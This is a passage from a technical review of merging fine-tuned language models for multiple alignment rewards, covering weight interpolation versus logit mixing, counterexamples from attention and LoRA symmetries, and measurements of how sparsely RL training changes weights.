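The rewritten objective above gives a tighter bound, because the penalized reward lost is exactly β times the KL divergence of the actual mixture from the ideal one. Endpoint errors of at most L change the mixture's log-probabilities by at most 2L, so the loss is at most 2βL, or 0.02 in this case. Neither bound is easy to apply to a real model, because L is the largest error over all possible answers, including ones the model almost never gives.

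### Whole answers and single tokens

The product rule applies to the probabilities of whole answers, but language models generate one token at a time. In practice, output mixing averages the models' logits for the next token, samples a token, and repeats. The result can differ greatly from the ideal compromise.

Suppose answers 1 and 2 in the example begin with the same word and differ from the second word on, while answer 3 begins with another word. Both endpoints give the shared word a probability of 95.3%, and so does their product. After that word the endpoints disagree completely, and the product splits evenly between answers 1 and 2. Answer 3 gets 4.7%, exactly what averaging the probabilities would give it, so the product loses its whole advantage over averaging.

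To get the right result, each token's score must also be multiplied by a measure of how well the endpoints agree about what follows:

Σ over all continuations of Π π_i(continuation)^μ_i

This factor is 1 when the endpoints agree perfectly and close to 0 when they disagree. After the shared word it is about 0.013, which is enough to raise answer 3 back to 79%. For real text, the sum covers far too many continuations to compute.

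Chan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They mixed its outputs for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to get physicists who were also authors. Token-by-token mixing gave too much probability to bland completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." They then scored 200 completions under a single prompt asking for a favorite physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-answer product but only 0.090 with the token-by-token version. Their remedy is to generate many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly reweight them, which approaches the true product as the number of partial answers grows.

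An interpolated model also generates one token at a time, so even if averaging weights had exactly the same effect as averaging logits, it would reproduce only the token-by-token mixture, not the mixture over whole responses. The two mixtures agree closely when the endpoints are similar, because the agreement factor then stays near 1.

### From averaged logits to averaged weights

Suppose that each logit is a linear function of the weights, h(θ) = h(θ₀) + g · (θ − θ₀), where g is a fixed list of slopes. Because the merge weights sum to one,

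h(Σλ_iθ_i) = Σλ_ih(θ_i)

The interpolated model then has exactly the averaged logits. With λ = μ, it is the ideal compromise for answers that involve a single choice and a token-by-token approximation of it for longer ones, so the preference weight can serve as the merge weight without correction.

This is consistent with the quadratic model, even though different curvatures can make λ = μ the wrong setting there. The penalized reward for objective i is a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_i), so its curvature near endpoint i depends on β and on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights, but not on the reward. If the endpoints are close together, both penalized rewards have nearly the same curvature in every direction, and interpolation in the quadratic model is then also optimal at λ = μ. Doubling a reward model's scores while keeping β fixed moves its endpoint further away instead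 of making the peak sharper. None of this holds for a user who cares only about the raw rewards.

If training changes only the final layer, and that layer is a plain matrix multiplication, the logits are exactly linear in the trained weights. Merging is then identical to output mixing, as *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* points out. Changes to earlier layers break this linearity because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. For a logit equal to the product of two weights a and b, the weighted average of the endpoints' logits exceeds the interpolated model's logit by λ(1 − λ)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂). Averaging LoRA's B and A matrices separately, as Tsoi and Dönmez did, introduces the same kind of error even in a network whose logits are linear in its full weight matrices.

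A Taylor expansion gives the error for any smooth network. Let d = θ₁ − θ₂, and let λ be the first model's share. The first endpoint lies (1 − λ)d away from the interpolated model, and the second lies −λd away. Expand each endpoint's logit around the interpolated model, then average the two expansions with weights λ and 1 − λ. The slope terms are λ(1 − λ)g · d and −(1 − λ)λg · d, so they cancel, which leaves

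average of the endpoints' logits − interpolated model's logit ≈ ½λ(1 − λ) · dᵀHd

Here H is the matrix of the logit's second derivatives. The error is largest at λ = 0.5 and, like the bound for SAGE, grows with the square of the distance between the endpoints. Rame and colleagues use this argument to prove that interpolating weights approximates averaging predictions.

The lemma covers any smooth output, so it applies to probabilities as well as logits. This causes no contradiction when the endpoints are very close together, because mixing logits and mixing probabilities give almost the same result. When the endpoints are as far apart as in the three-answer example, mixing logits gives the compromise answer 79% and mixing probabilities gives it 5%, and an interpolated model can't match both. The linear account predicts the better result, 79%, only if the logits, rather than the probabilities,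 are close to linear.

Modest errors in the logits can change the output probabilities substantially. If curvature lowers the logit of answer 3 by 1 at the midpoint, that answer's probability falls from 79% to 58%. If curvature lowers the logit by 2, all three answers become equally likely.

### Endpoints trained with different penalties

Developers may tune β separately for each reward, and equal merge weights then no longer represent equal preferences. If endpoint i was trained with strength β_i, its log-probabilities contain R_i/β_i, so the ideal compromise for strength β is

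π ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σc_i) · Π π_i^c_i, where c_i = μ_iβ_i/β

With linear logits, the corresponding weights are θ₀ + Σc_iδ_i. Choosing β = Σμ_jβ_j makes the coefficients sum to one, which gives an ordinary interpolation with

λ_i = μ_iβ_i / Σμ_jβ_j

Suppose the first endpoint was trained with β = 0.1 and the second with β = 0.05, so training pushed the second one harder. For a user who cares equally about both rewards, the right weights are 2/3 on the first model and 1/3 on the second. An even average would suit a user who cares twice as much about the second reward. If the user who cares equally wants the compromise to have β = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 goes to the starting model.

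The same algebra works with a single trained model. Liu and colleagues show that raising its whole-answer probabilities to the power λ, multiplying them by the reference model's probabilities raised to the power 1 − λ, and normalizing gives the optimum for a KL penalty of β/λ, where β is the penalty used in training. Under the linear approximation, halving the model's weight change from the reference therefore has the same effect as retraining with β doubled.

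### Tests of linearity in fine-tuned networks

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the linear assumption on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight image-classification tasks, then applied the resulting deltas to a linear approximation of the network around the starting model. Accuracy on the individual tasks fell significantly, whereas it would hardly have changed if fine-tuning had stayed within the range where the network is linear. Adding a scaled sum of all eight deltas to the starting model gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in one of the smaller networks and 57.1% in its linear approximation. For the largest network, the figures were 85.1% and 75.2%.

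These results rule out strict linearity for CLIP, but interpolation doesn't require it. The error formula depends on curvature between the two endpoints, whereas the CLIP test measures curvature between each endpoint and the starting model. If curvature is the same in every direction and the two deltas are equally long and at right angles, the error at the midpoint is half the linear approximation's error at an endpoint. This error is even smaller if the deltas partly point the same way.

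Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this weaker property in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. They interpolated pairs of models fine-tuned from one pretrained model on different tasks, then compared each layer's activations in the interpolated model with the average of the two fine-tuned models' activations. In image classifiers and T5 text models, the directions nearly matched and the lengths were close to equal. In a small image network, longer pretraining improved the match, while the length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two tasks made little difference. Zhou and colleagues also derived a bound with the same factor of ½λ(1 − λ) and the same squared distance as the formula above, and the deviations they measured correlated strongly with this bound.

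A close match between activations doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, since an error of 1 in a logit of 7 is relatively small but can change the probabilities a lot. Successful merging also depends on the choice of tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to "weight disentanglement", which means that each delta changes the network's outputs only on its own task's inputs. They define it for tasks with no inputs in common. Helpfulness and harmlessness rewards often apply to the same prompt, so their deltas can't be separated by input, and success at merging separate classification tasks is only weak evidence that these deltas will merge well.

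Developers can also make the linear assumption true by training the linear approximation itself, which is called tangent-space fine-tuning. In the CLIP experiments, this raised the combined model's accuracy from 71.4% to 76.5% in the smaller network and from 85.1% to 88.5% in the largest. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports that its method for reducing interference between deltas performs well on the text model T5-Base, with trends similar to those on images.

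A milder option is to penalize distance from the starting weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove that under such a penalty, the upper bound on how far the weights can move levels off instead of growing steadily with training time. They also bound how far the fine-tuned network's outputs can differ from those of its linear version, but this bound keeps growing as training continues. Their proofs assume a squared-error loss and a penalty on the weights themselves. KL regularization restricts only a model's outputs, so it doesn't directly limit the distance between endpoints. The learning rate may also matter, because in Li and colleagues' theory, the part of a merged model's error bound that concerns new examples grows with the square of the learning rate.

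None of these experiments compares an interpolated language model's logits with the averaged logits of two models trained on competing rewards, which would be the most direct test. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who mixed the chat model Zephyr-7B with its starting model. Averaging the weights worked, but somewhat worse than averaging the logits.

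## Counterexamples: why interpolation carries no general guarantee

The quadratic and linear accounts both rest on assumptions about how a network's outputs depend on its weights. Without those assumptions, it is possible that no average of the endpoint models is the best compromise. Theorem 2 of *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* proves this with a counterexample small enough to work by hand. The hypothesis in *Rewarded soups* that, for every μ, some λ is optimal therefore does not hold in general.

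### A network with three answers

The network chooses among three answers. Its only input is the number 1, which feeds three hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A 3 × 3 matrix then turns the three hidden values into logits. The reference model gives every answer the same probability, β is 1, and reward i is 1 for answer i and 0 for the others.

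Under KL regularization, the best model for reward i therefore has a logit of 1 for answer i and 0 for the rest. In the proof, endpoint i achieves this through hidden neuron i alone. The weight into that neuron is 1, the weight from it to answer i is 1, and every other weight is 0. In the average of the three endpoints, both of these weights become λᵢ. The signal passes through both, so the logits are

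(λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²)

For a user with preference weights (0, 1/3, 2/3), the product rule gives ideal logits of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any constant because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To match them, the merge weights would have to be √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). Since t equals λ₁², it can't be negative, so the sum of the three roots is smallest at t = 0, where it is about 1.39. Merge weights must sum to one, so no valid merge produces the ideal logits.

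The shortfall in this example is small. The best average, at roughly λ = (0, 0.3, 0.7), has a penalized reward about 0.004 below the optimum, or about 12 percent of the 0.037 that direct training gains over the reference model. The theorem proves that interpolation can miss the optimum, but it doesn't estimate how large the shortfall would be for a real language model.

The failure also depends on which neurons the endpoints use. Since the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, every endpoint could use neuron 1 instead without changing its behavior. The average would then have a weight of 1 into that neuron and weights of λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ out of it, which gives logits of (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃). Setting λ = μ would then produce the ideal compromise for every user.

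Matching the neurons doesn't always help. In the quadratic examples, unequal curvature alone moves the optimum off the line between the endpoints. Theorem 2 also covers penalties other than the usual KL divergence. For many of these, averaging fails even in a network whose weights are its logits, because the product rule no longer holds. Suppose the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the usual order, and the reference is again uniform. One endpoint gives the three answers 60, 20 and 20 percent, and the other 20, 60 and 20 percent. For an even preference, the ideal model gives the third answer 23.4 percent, but averaging the weights gives it 22.4 percent.

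### Attention layers with interchangeable weights

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, allow many more rewrites than reordering neurons. Their attention layers determine how much each token draws on the others. A layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by W_K to get a key, then scores every query against every key. The scores depend on the two matrices only through their product, so flipping both signs changes nothing:

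(−W_Q)(−W_K)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Averaging a model's weights with those of its flipped copy changes the attention scores. If the flipped copy has share λ, averaging multiplies both matrices by 1 − 2λ and the scores by (1 − 2λ)². At λ = 0.5 every score is zero, so the layer attends equally to all available tokens. Mixing the two models' outputs would have no effect, because the outputs are identical.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* compares interpolation with output mixing on two copies of T5-Large, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. The two methods initially performed about equally well across eleven preference weights. After the signs of the query and key matrices in one model's last two layers were flipped, interpolation performed noticeably worse than output mixing.

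Sign flips are one of many weight changes that leave attention scores unchanged. W_Q can be multiplied by any invertible matrix M if W_K is multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that the matrices that carry information out of an attention head have the same freedom, and that the heads themselves can be reordered. Many language models rotate queries and keys according to each token's position, which rules out most choices of M but still allows sign flips, because flipping a vector before or after a rotation gives the same result.

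Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, use this freedom to stop others from merging a published model. They fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers and merged them in pairs by adding scaled deltas to the pretrained weights, which is close to interpolation but doesn't require the shares to sum to one. Merges of a scene classifier with each of seven other models averaged 78.1 percent accuracy. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the scene classifier's attention matrices by random invertible matrices and their inverses. The classifier worked as well as before, but its merges averaged 3.8 percent. Rotating its weights back as close as possible to the other model's raised this only to 5.4 percent.

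### Averaging LoRA factors or their products

LoRA has the same ambiguity, because BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible M. If B and A are single numbers, for example, the pairs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both encode an update of 2, so the two models are identical. Averaging the factors gives (0, 0), which erases the update, while averaging the products correctly gives 2.

For two adapters, with λ as the first one's share, averaging the factors gives

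(λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)(λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂) = λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last term contains the cross terms. Subtracting the whole expression from the average of the products, λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂, leaves

λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The two methods therefore agree whenever the adapters share either factor. Otherwise, they differ most at the halfway point. In the one-number example, the difference there is ¼ · 4 · 2 = 2, which equals the whole update.

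One reason to average factors anyway is that the result can always be stored in an adapter of the same rank. The average of two rank-8 products can have rank 16, which doesn't fit in a rank-8 adapter. One baseline in *Latent Merger* (2026) averages the full updates, then keeps the best approximation of the original rank. The rank limit doesn't apply if a developer adds the averaged update to the model's full weights.

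In tests reported in *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging A and B separately typically scored over 10 percent worse on average than merging their products. *TwistedMerge* (2026) isolates the ambiguity by rewriting trained adapters into equivalent factors and merging them again. Naive averages of the factors changed with the rewriting, while merges based on the full updates stayed stable. The experiment used a small image network with a single adapted layer, but the algebra is the same in a language model.

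Several recent methods try to remove the ambiguity before averaging. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) merges adapters trained on preference data after rotating their factors toward a common reference. The rotation prevents cancellation caused only by different orientations, but the merged product still combines factors from different adapters. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the average through distances that are the same for all equivalent factorizations. For attention layers, *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) merges the query–key products, then splits the result into factors.

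### What a shared starting model rules out

Defenders of interpolation can reply that these counterexamples show only that incompatible endpoints exist, not that fine-tuning produces them. Copies of one pretrained model begin with the same neuron order and the same signs, and their weights usually change little during fine-tuning. Flipping a weight's sign while keeping its size means changing it by 200 percent, whereas the deltas in *MAP* were only 1 to 2 percent. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, ordinary fine-tuning on the scene dataset moved the query and key matrices an average distance of 0.3 from their pretrained values, compared with 270.3 after the deliberate rewriting.

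*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) tests the reply for neuron order. It takes two copies of RoBERTa, a text model, fine-tuned on different emotion-classification datasets, and compares each neuron's weights in one copy with those of every neuron in the other. Neurons in the same position had by far the closest weights, so the matching algorithm left the order unchanged. Matching neurons by their activations suggested a new order, but applying it made the merged model perform far worse than plain averaging did. The test didn't examine signs in attention layers or models trained on competing rewards. Still, it supports Crisostomi's view that when models share a pretrained starting point, interference between tasks is a bigger problem than misalignment of their weights.

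LoRA factors are an exception, because a shared pretrained model doesn't guarantee shared factors. Training usually starts with B at zero and A random, so all runs begin with the same outputs, but different random seeds give different A matrices. Suppose one run starts from A₀ and another from −A₀, with the same data in the same order. Every gradient in the second run is the negative of the corresponding gradient in the first, so both learn the same update with opposite factors, as with (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that under Adam, a standard training algorithm, this equivalence holds for sign flips and reorderings of LoRA's r components but not for other choices of M. Two random seeds almost never give exact opposites, but they give unrelated matrices. Starting every endpoint from the same A avoids this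 mismatch at the outset, and if the products are averaged instead, the choice of factors doesn't matter.

### What the reply leaves unproved

Even when the endpoints aren't flipped copies of each other, the best compromise may not lie on the line between them. Moving the endpoints closer together doesn't necessarily increase the share of the possible gain that interpolation captures. In the quadratic model, halving the distance quarters both the reward that interpolation loses compared with direct training and the reward available to gain. In the earlier two-parameter example, direct training improves an even-handed user's reward by 0.34 over either endpoint, and interpolation improves it by 0.25, or 74 percent of the possible gain. That percentage is the same however close together the endpoints are.

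Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, derive the quadratic model's equal-curvature condition for two training losses. They treat a gap between merging and joint training (training one model on both losses) as evidence that the curvatures differ.

They found such a gap between merging and joint training with two adapters for the same pretrained model, Qwen3-8B. The task was to judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being safe or correct. One adapter was trained on single labeled answers and the other on pairs of contrasting answers. Training on both kinds of data gave an average macro-F1 (which weights both verdicts equally) of 90.4 across six criteria. Merging the adapters gave only 86.6, even with the best tested λ for each criterion, while the single-answer adapter alone scored 87.9.

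This test is hard on merging because only single-answer judgments counted toward the score, so a merged model got no credit for being good at comparing pairs, and because Zangooei and colleagues had designed the pairs to favor joint training. Earlier work on a judge called Prometheus 2 found the opposite, with merging ahead of joint training. Zangooei and colleagues attribute that result to separately collected datasets, which give the two models largely independent errors that averaging can reduce. So when the models share a starting model, either method can win, depending on the data.

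Calibration needs its own proof even when the path passes through every ideal compromise, as *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* points out in a remark on its theorem. Consider a model with two weights, a and b, that chooses between two answers. The first answer's logit exceeds the second's by ab. The starting model has weights (0, 3), so it has no preference. With β = 1, one reward favors the first answer by 2, and the model trained for it has weights (1, 2). The other reward favors the second answer by 4, and its model has weights (−1, 4). If λ is the second model's share, the averaged model favors the first answer by

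(1 − 2λ)(2 + 2λ)

This falls steadily from 2 to −4 as λ rises, so for every preference, some λ gives exactly the result of direct training. A user who cares equally about both rewards should get a model that favors the second answer by 1, which means giving it 73 percent of the time. That requires a λ of about 0.65, but λ = 0.5 returns the starting model, which gives each answer half the time.

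## Measurements of how far alignment training moves the weights

In both mathematical arguments for interpolation, the predicted error grows with the square of the distance between the endpoint models, so interpolation should work better when they are close together. Researchers can measure this distance in published models by subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually changes the weights less than supervised fine-tuning does, but models whose weights changed little don't always merge well.

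### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models, which together covered seven methods of RL or preference training, with their starting models. It counted a parameter as unchanged if its value had moved by no more than 10⁻⁵ in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. By this count, 68.5 to 96.0 percent of parameters were unchanged, depending on the model, compared with 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Even after more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's parameters were unchanged.

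Every layer had a similar proportion of changed parameters, except the normalization layers, which hardly changed. In the four models with reported update ranks, the update matrices averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. A rank-8 LoRA update, by contrast, can change every entry but has very low rank.

Rank counts every independent direction in a matrix, however small its singular value. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so small singular values add little to it. An update can therefore have full rank but low stable rank. Rounding can cause this because it changes each entry separately, which adds many small singular values. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked stable rank while training Qwen3-8B and found that RL ended with a low-dimensional update.

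Separate runs from one starting model tend to change many of the same parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs of DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The runs differed only in their random seed and shared about 60 percent of their changed parameters, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. When the seed, data and training method all differed, 59 percent of the parameters that one run changed also changed in the other, compared with 23 percent expected by chance.

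### Training data matters more than the KL penalty

Removing the KL penalty changed the sparsity little, even though KL regularization seems a likely cause of it. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the penalty, using a variant of GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With the penalty, 69.8 percent of parameters stayed the same, compared with 68.8 percent without it.

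The source of the training answers made a much larger difference. Supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself left 91.2 percent of the model's weights unchanged, although it normally changes nearly all of them. DPO left 81.4 percent of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's weights unchanged when the data was close to the model's own outputs, but only 7.7 percent of Zephyr-7B-beta's weights when the data was further from the model's outputs. These comparisons involve different models, and the developers didn't always publish their settings, so some of the difference could come from learning rates.

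Preference training therefore doesn't guarantee that most weights stay unchanged. A helpfulness model trained on answers that other models wrote could differ from its starting model in almost every weight.

In a more controlled comparison, Shen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left 8.1 percent of Qwen3-8B-Base's weights unchanged. They then trained the fine-tuned model further in two ways, both using mathematics prompts and the model's own answers. RL left 77.2 percent of the weights unchanged, while on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on every token, left 51.6 percent unchanged. How much the weights change evidently depends on the form of the feedback as well as the source of the answers.

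### What rounding hides

Much of the sparsity comes from storing weights in bfloat16. This format has only 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger weights. A stored weight changes only if training moves it by at least half a gap, which is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.010010, where the neighboring bfloat16 values are 0.009949 and 0.010071. At a typical RL learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, each training step moves the weight by about 0.000003. After one upward step, the exact value is 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.010010. If the computer keeps only the rounded value, the next step begins at 0.010010 again and the weight never changes.

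The training program usually adds up the steps in a separate 32-bit copy of the weight. After ten steps the copy holds 0.010040, just under halfway to the next bfloat16 value. The eleventh step takes it past halfway, and the stored bfloat16 weight changes to 0.010071. If training stopped after ten steps, the 32-bit copy would have moved by 0.3 percent, but the bfloat16 weight would be unchanged.

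Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, observed this effect in five models they trained by RL on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99 percent of parameters had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The median weight was between 0.0098 and 0.0177, so most weights had to move in one direction for many steps before their bfloat16 values changed. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates, so more of its updates change the bfloat16 values.

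Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that training leaves most parameters unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Path Not Taken*, because most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a finding that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates the sparsity. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), whose experiments include DPO, also says that 32-bit updates can change every parameter. Most of the parameters that appeared unchanged have therefore probably moved slightly.

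The share of parameters counted as unchanged also depends on the test. A fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ misses real changes in very small weights, so a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ still counts as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead count a parameter as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value is identical before and after training. Their figures for RL range from 36 to 92 percent unchanged. For the mathematics model DeepScaleR-1.5B, they report 53.8 percent, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4 percent using the fixed tolerance.

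The tolerance probably doesn't explain the whole 24-percentage-point gap between the two counts. For weights above about 0.002 in magnitude, neighboring bfloat16 values are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, so both tests detect the same changes. Only about 6 percent of weights are smaller than 0.002 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model that Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

Rounding can also affect interpolation. Suppose one endpoint moved the weight above to 0.010071 and the other left it at 0.010010. Saving the merged model in bfloat16 erases a change this small if the merge weight on the first endpoint is below 0.5, and keeps all of it if the merge weight is above 0.5. Saving the merged model in 32-bit precision avoids the problem.

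### The three-gate account

Rounding explains why small changes disappear, but not why RL produces small changes or why separate runs alter the same parameters. Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation with three parts, which they call gates.

The first gate limits the size of each step. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the new and old models is approximately

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

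Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to changes in the weights. If a step produces a KL divergence of at most K, and the sensitivity is at least f in every direction the step can take, then approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/f)

This limit can hold without a KL penalty. RL adjusts the probabilities of answers that the current model already gives, and many RL methods also cap how much an answer's probability can change in one update. Zhu and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed bounded in a run with no penalty, which fits the finding that removing the penalty barely affects sparsity.

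However, the limit applies to a single step, and many small steps can add up to a large change. It also becomes very loose when f is close to zero, because the weights can then move far without changing the answers much.

The second gate is the structure of the pretrained model, which determines where the changes go. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL tends to move weights in directions to which the model is less sensitive. To test this, they used "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix, as a proxy for sensitive parameters. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict. It also barely altered the main directions of the weight matrices, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them noticeably. Two preference-trained Llama models, one using DPO and the other a similar method, SimPO, showed the same pattern as the RL models.

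To test whether the pretrained weights cause this pattern, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's behavior. They rotated some attention matrices and, in one layer, reordered the attention heads, then repeated the RL run. In the rewritten layers, the changed parameters overlapped with those from the original run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in other layers remained high. This shows that which parameters change depends on the pretrained weights. It is weaker evidence that RL preferentially moves weights in insensitive directions, because a rotation would also move an otherwise identical update to different parameters.

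The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest remaining changes and makes the pattern look sparser than it is. But since the 32-bit copy still accumulates small steps, Zhu and colleagues argue that some parameters must consistently receive weaker updates than others.

### Few changes, a small norm and a small KL divergence

A model can be "close" to its starting model because few parameters changed, because the change in weights has a small norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), or because both models give answers similar probabilities. None of these implies either of the others, as the made-up examples in the table show.

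| Change to the weights | Parameters changed | Norm of the delta | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 0.01, but its input is 1,000, so a logit moves by 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.69 for two answers that were equally likely |
| A weight into a neuron that is never active moves by 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| A million weights each move by 0.000001, with little effect on the logits | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | close to 0 |
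| Two attention matrices rotate so that their effects cancel | nearly all in both matrices | can be large | 0 |

The first change alters few weights and moves them only a short distance, yet it raises one answer's probability from 50 to 99.995 percent. The last change, a rotation, leaves every answer unchanged, but averaging the rotated model with the original could ruin the affected layer, as in the earlier attention-layer examples.

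Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights much further than RL in two papers that measured both. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics in three ways, and the norm of the update was 6.5 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 2.36 for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers and 0.78 for RL. In *Decouple before Integration* (2026), the supervised delta is about 30 times as long as the RL delta, so a simple combination of the two is mostly the supervised one. Merging two endpoints with equal weights can therefore give them very unequal influence on the result.

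In experiments by Shen and colleagues, on-policy distillation produced a weight update with a substantially larger norm than RL did, but the two updates ended with a similar stable rank.

### Sparse models that merge badly

Wu and colleagues found that several published models trained by RL on questions with checkable answers merge poorly, even though this kind of training tends to produce sparse deltas. The table gives their results for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder, competition-style ones. Each cell gives the accuracy of the two endpoints, then that of their plain average.

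| Endpoints | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 87.3, 90.8 → 82.4 | 72.5, 80.1 → 63.0 |
| MATH-RL and GPG | 87.3, 84.2 → 83.0 | 72.5, 77.6 → 63.3 |
| Oat-Zero and GPG | 90.8, 84.2 → 78.4 | 80.1, 77.6 → 60.8 |
| Two supervised models | 86.8, 86.2 → 94.2 | 71.5, 45.5 → 71.9 |

Every model made by averaging the weights of two RL models scored below both endpoints and below the starting model. On MATH, the averaged models fell 12 to 18 points short of the endpoints' mean accuracy, a large barrier. Four merging methods more elaborate than averaging also scored below the endpoints' mean in every case.

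Wu and colleagues designed a method to repair the damage. Where two deltas have opposite signs, it keeps the change from whichever model is more sensitive to that parameter. It also randomly drops some of the smaller changes that only one model made, then scales up the rest. For the merge of MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, the method raised accuracy to 86.6 percent on GSM8K and 70.8 percent on MATH, roughly the level of the starting model. All three RL merges made with the method still scored below the starting model on MATH, so merging erased all of RL's gains there.

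Results were more mixed for the smaller models. Plain averages of pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter RL models scored slightly below their starting model on GSM8K. On MATH, they scored well above it but below both of the models being averaged. Two different pairs have identical reported scores on both tests, so one entry may be an error.

Wu and colleagues also averaged DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, with DeepCoder, a programming model. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, the two original models scored 32.9 and 36.6 percent, and the averaged model scored 15.2 percent. Sixty-six percent of the weights had changed in neither original model, and only 1.9 percent had moved in opposite directions, so sign conflicts alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

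The evidence for a contrast with supervised fine-tuning is weaker than the evidence for the losses themselves. One of the two 7-billion-parameter supervised models was poor at MATH, so averaging them mostly recovered the ability of the better one. The average of two smaller supervised models scored 3.7 points below the mean of their separate MATH scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge having trouble finding comparable RL and supervised models trained from the same starting model.

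The scoring may also have been unreliable. DeepCoder scored 57.3 percent on MATH but 4.8 percent on the easier GSM8K, which suggests that the answer-extraction program sometimes missed correct answers. Some of the losses after merging could therefore reflect changes in how the models present their answers.

### Why nearly orthogonal updates can interfere

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure of averaging to the directions of the deltas. They measured the cosine similarity between two RL models' deltas in each layer, which is 1 if the deltas point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For both pairs they measured, it was close to 0 in nearly every layer. They suggest that each RL run finds its own shortcut to better answers and that averaging breaks both.

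Orthogonality by itself doesn't explain the damage. The squared distance between two endpoints is

‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² = ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² − 2δ₁ · δ₂

If the deltas are orthogonal and equally long, the last term is zero and the endpoints are only about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the starting model. In the equal-curvature quadratic model, the midpoint would then keep half of what each endpoint gained on its own reward. That could explain a smaller improvement, but not a score below the starting model's.

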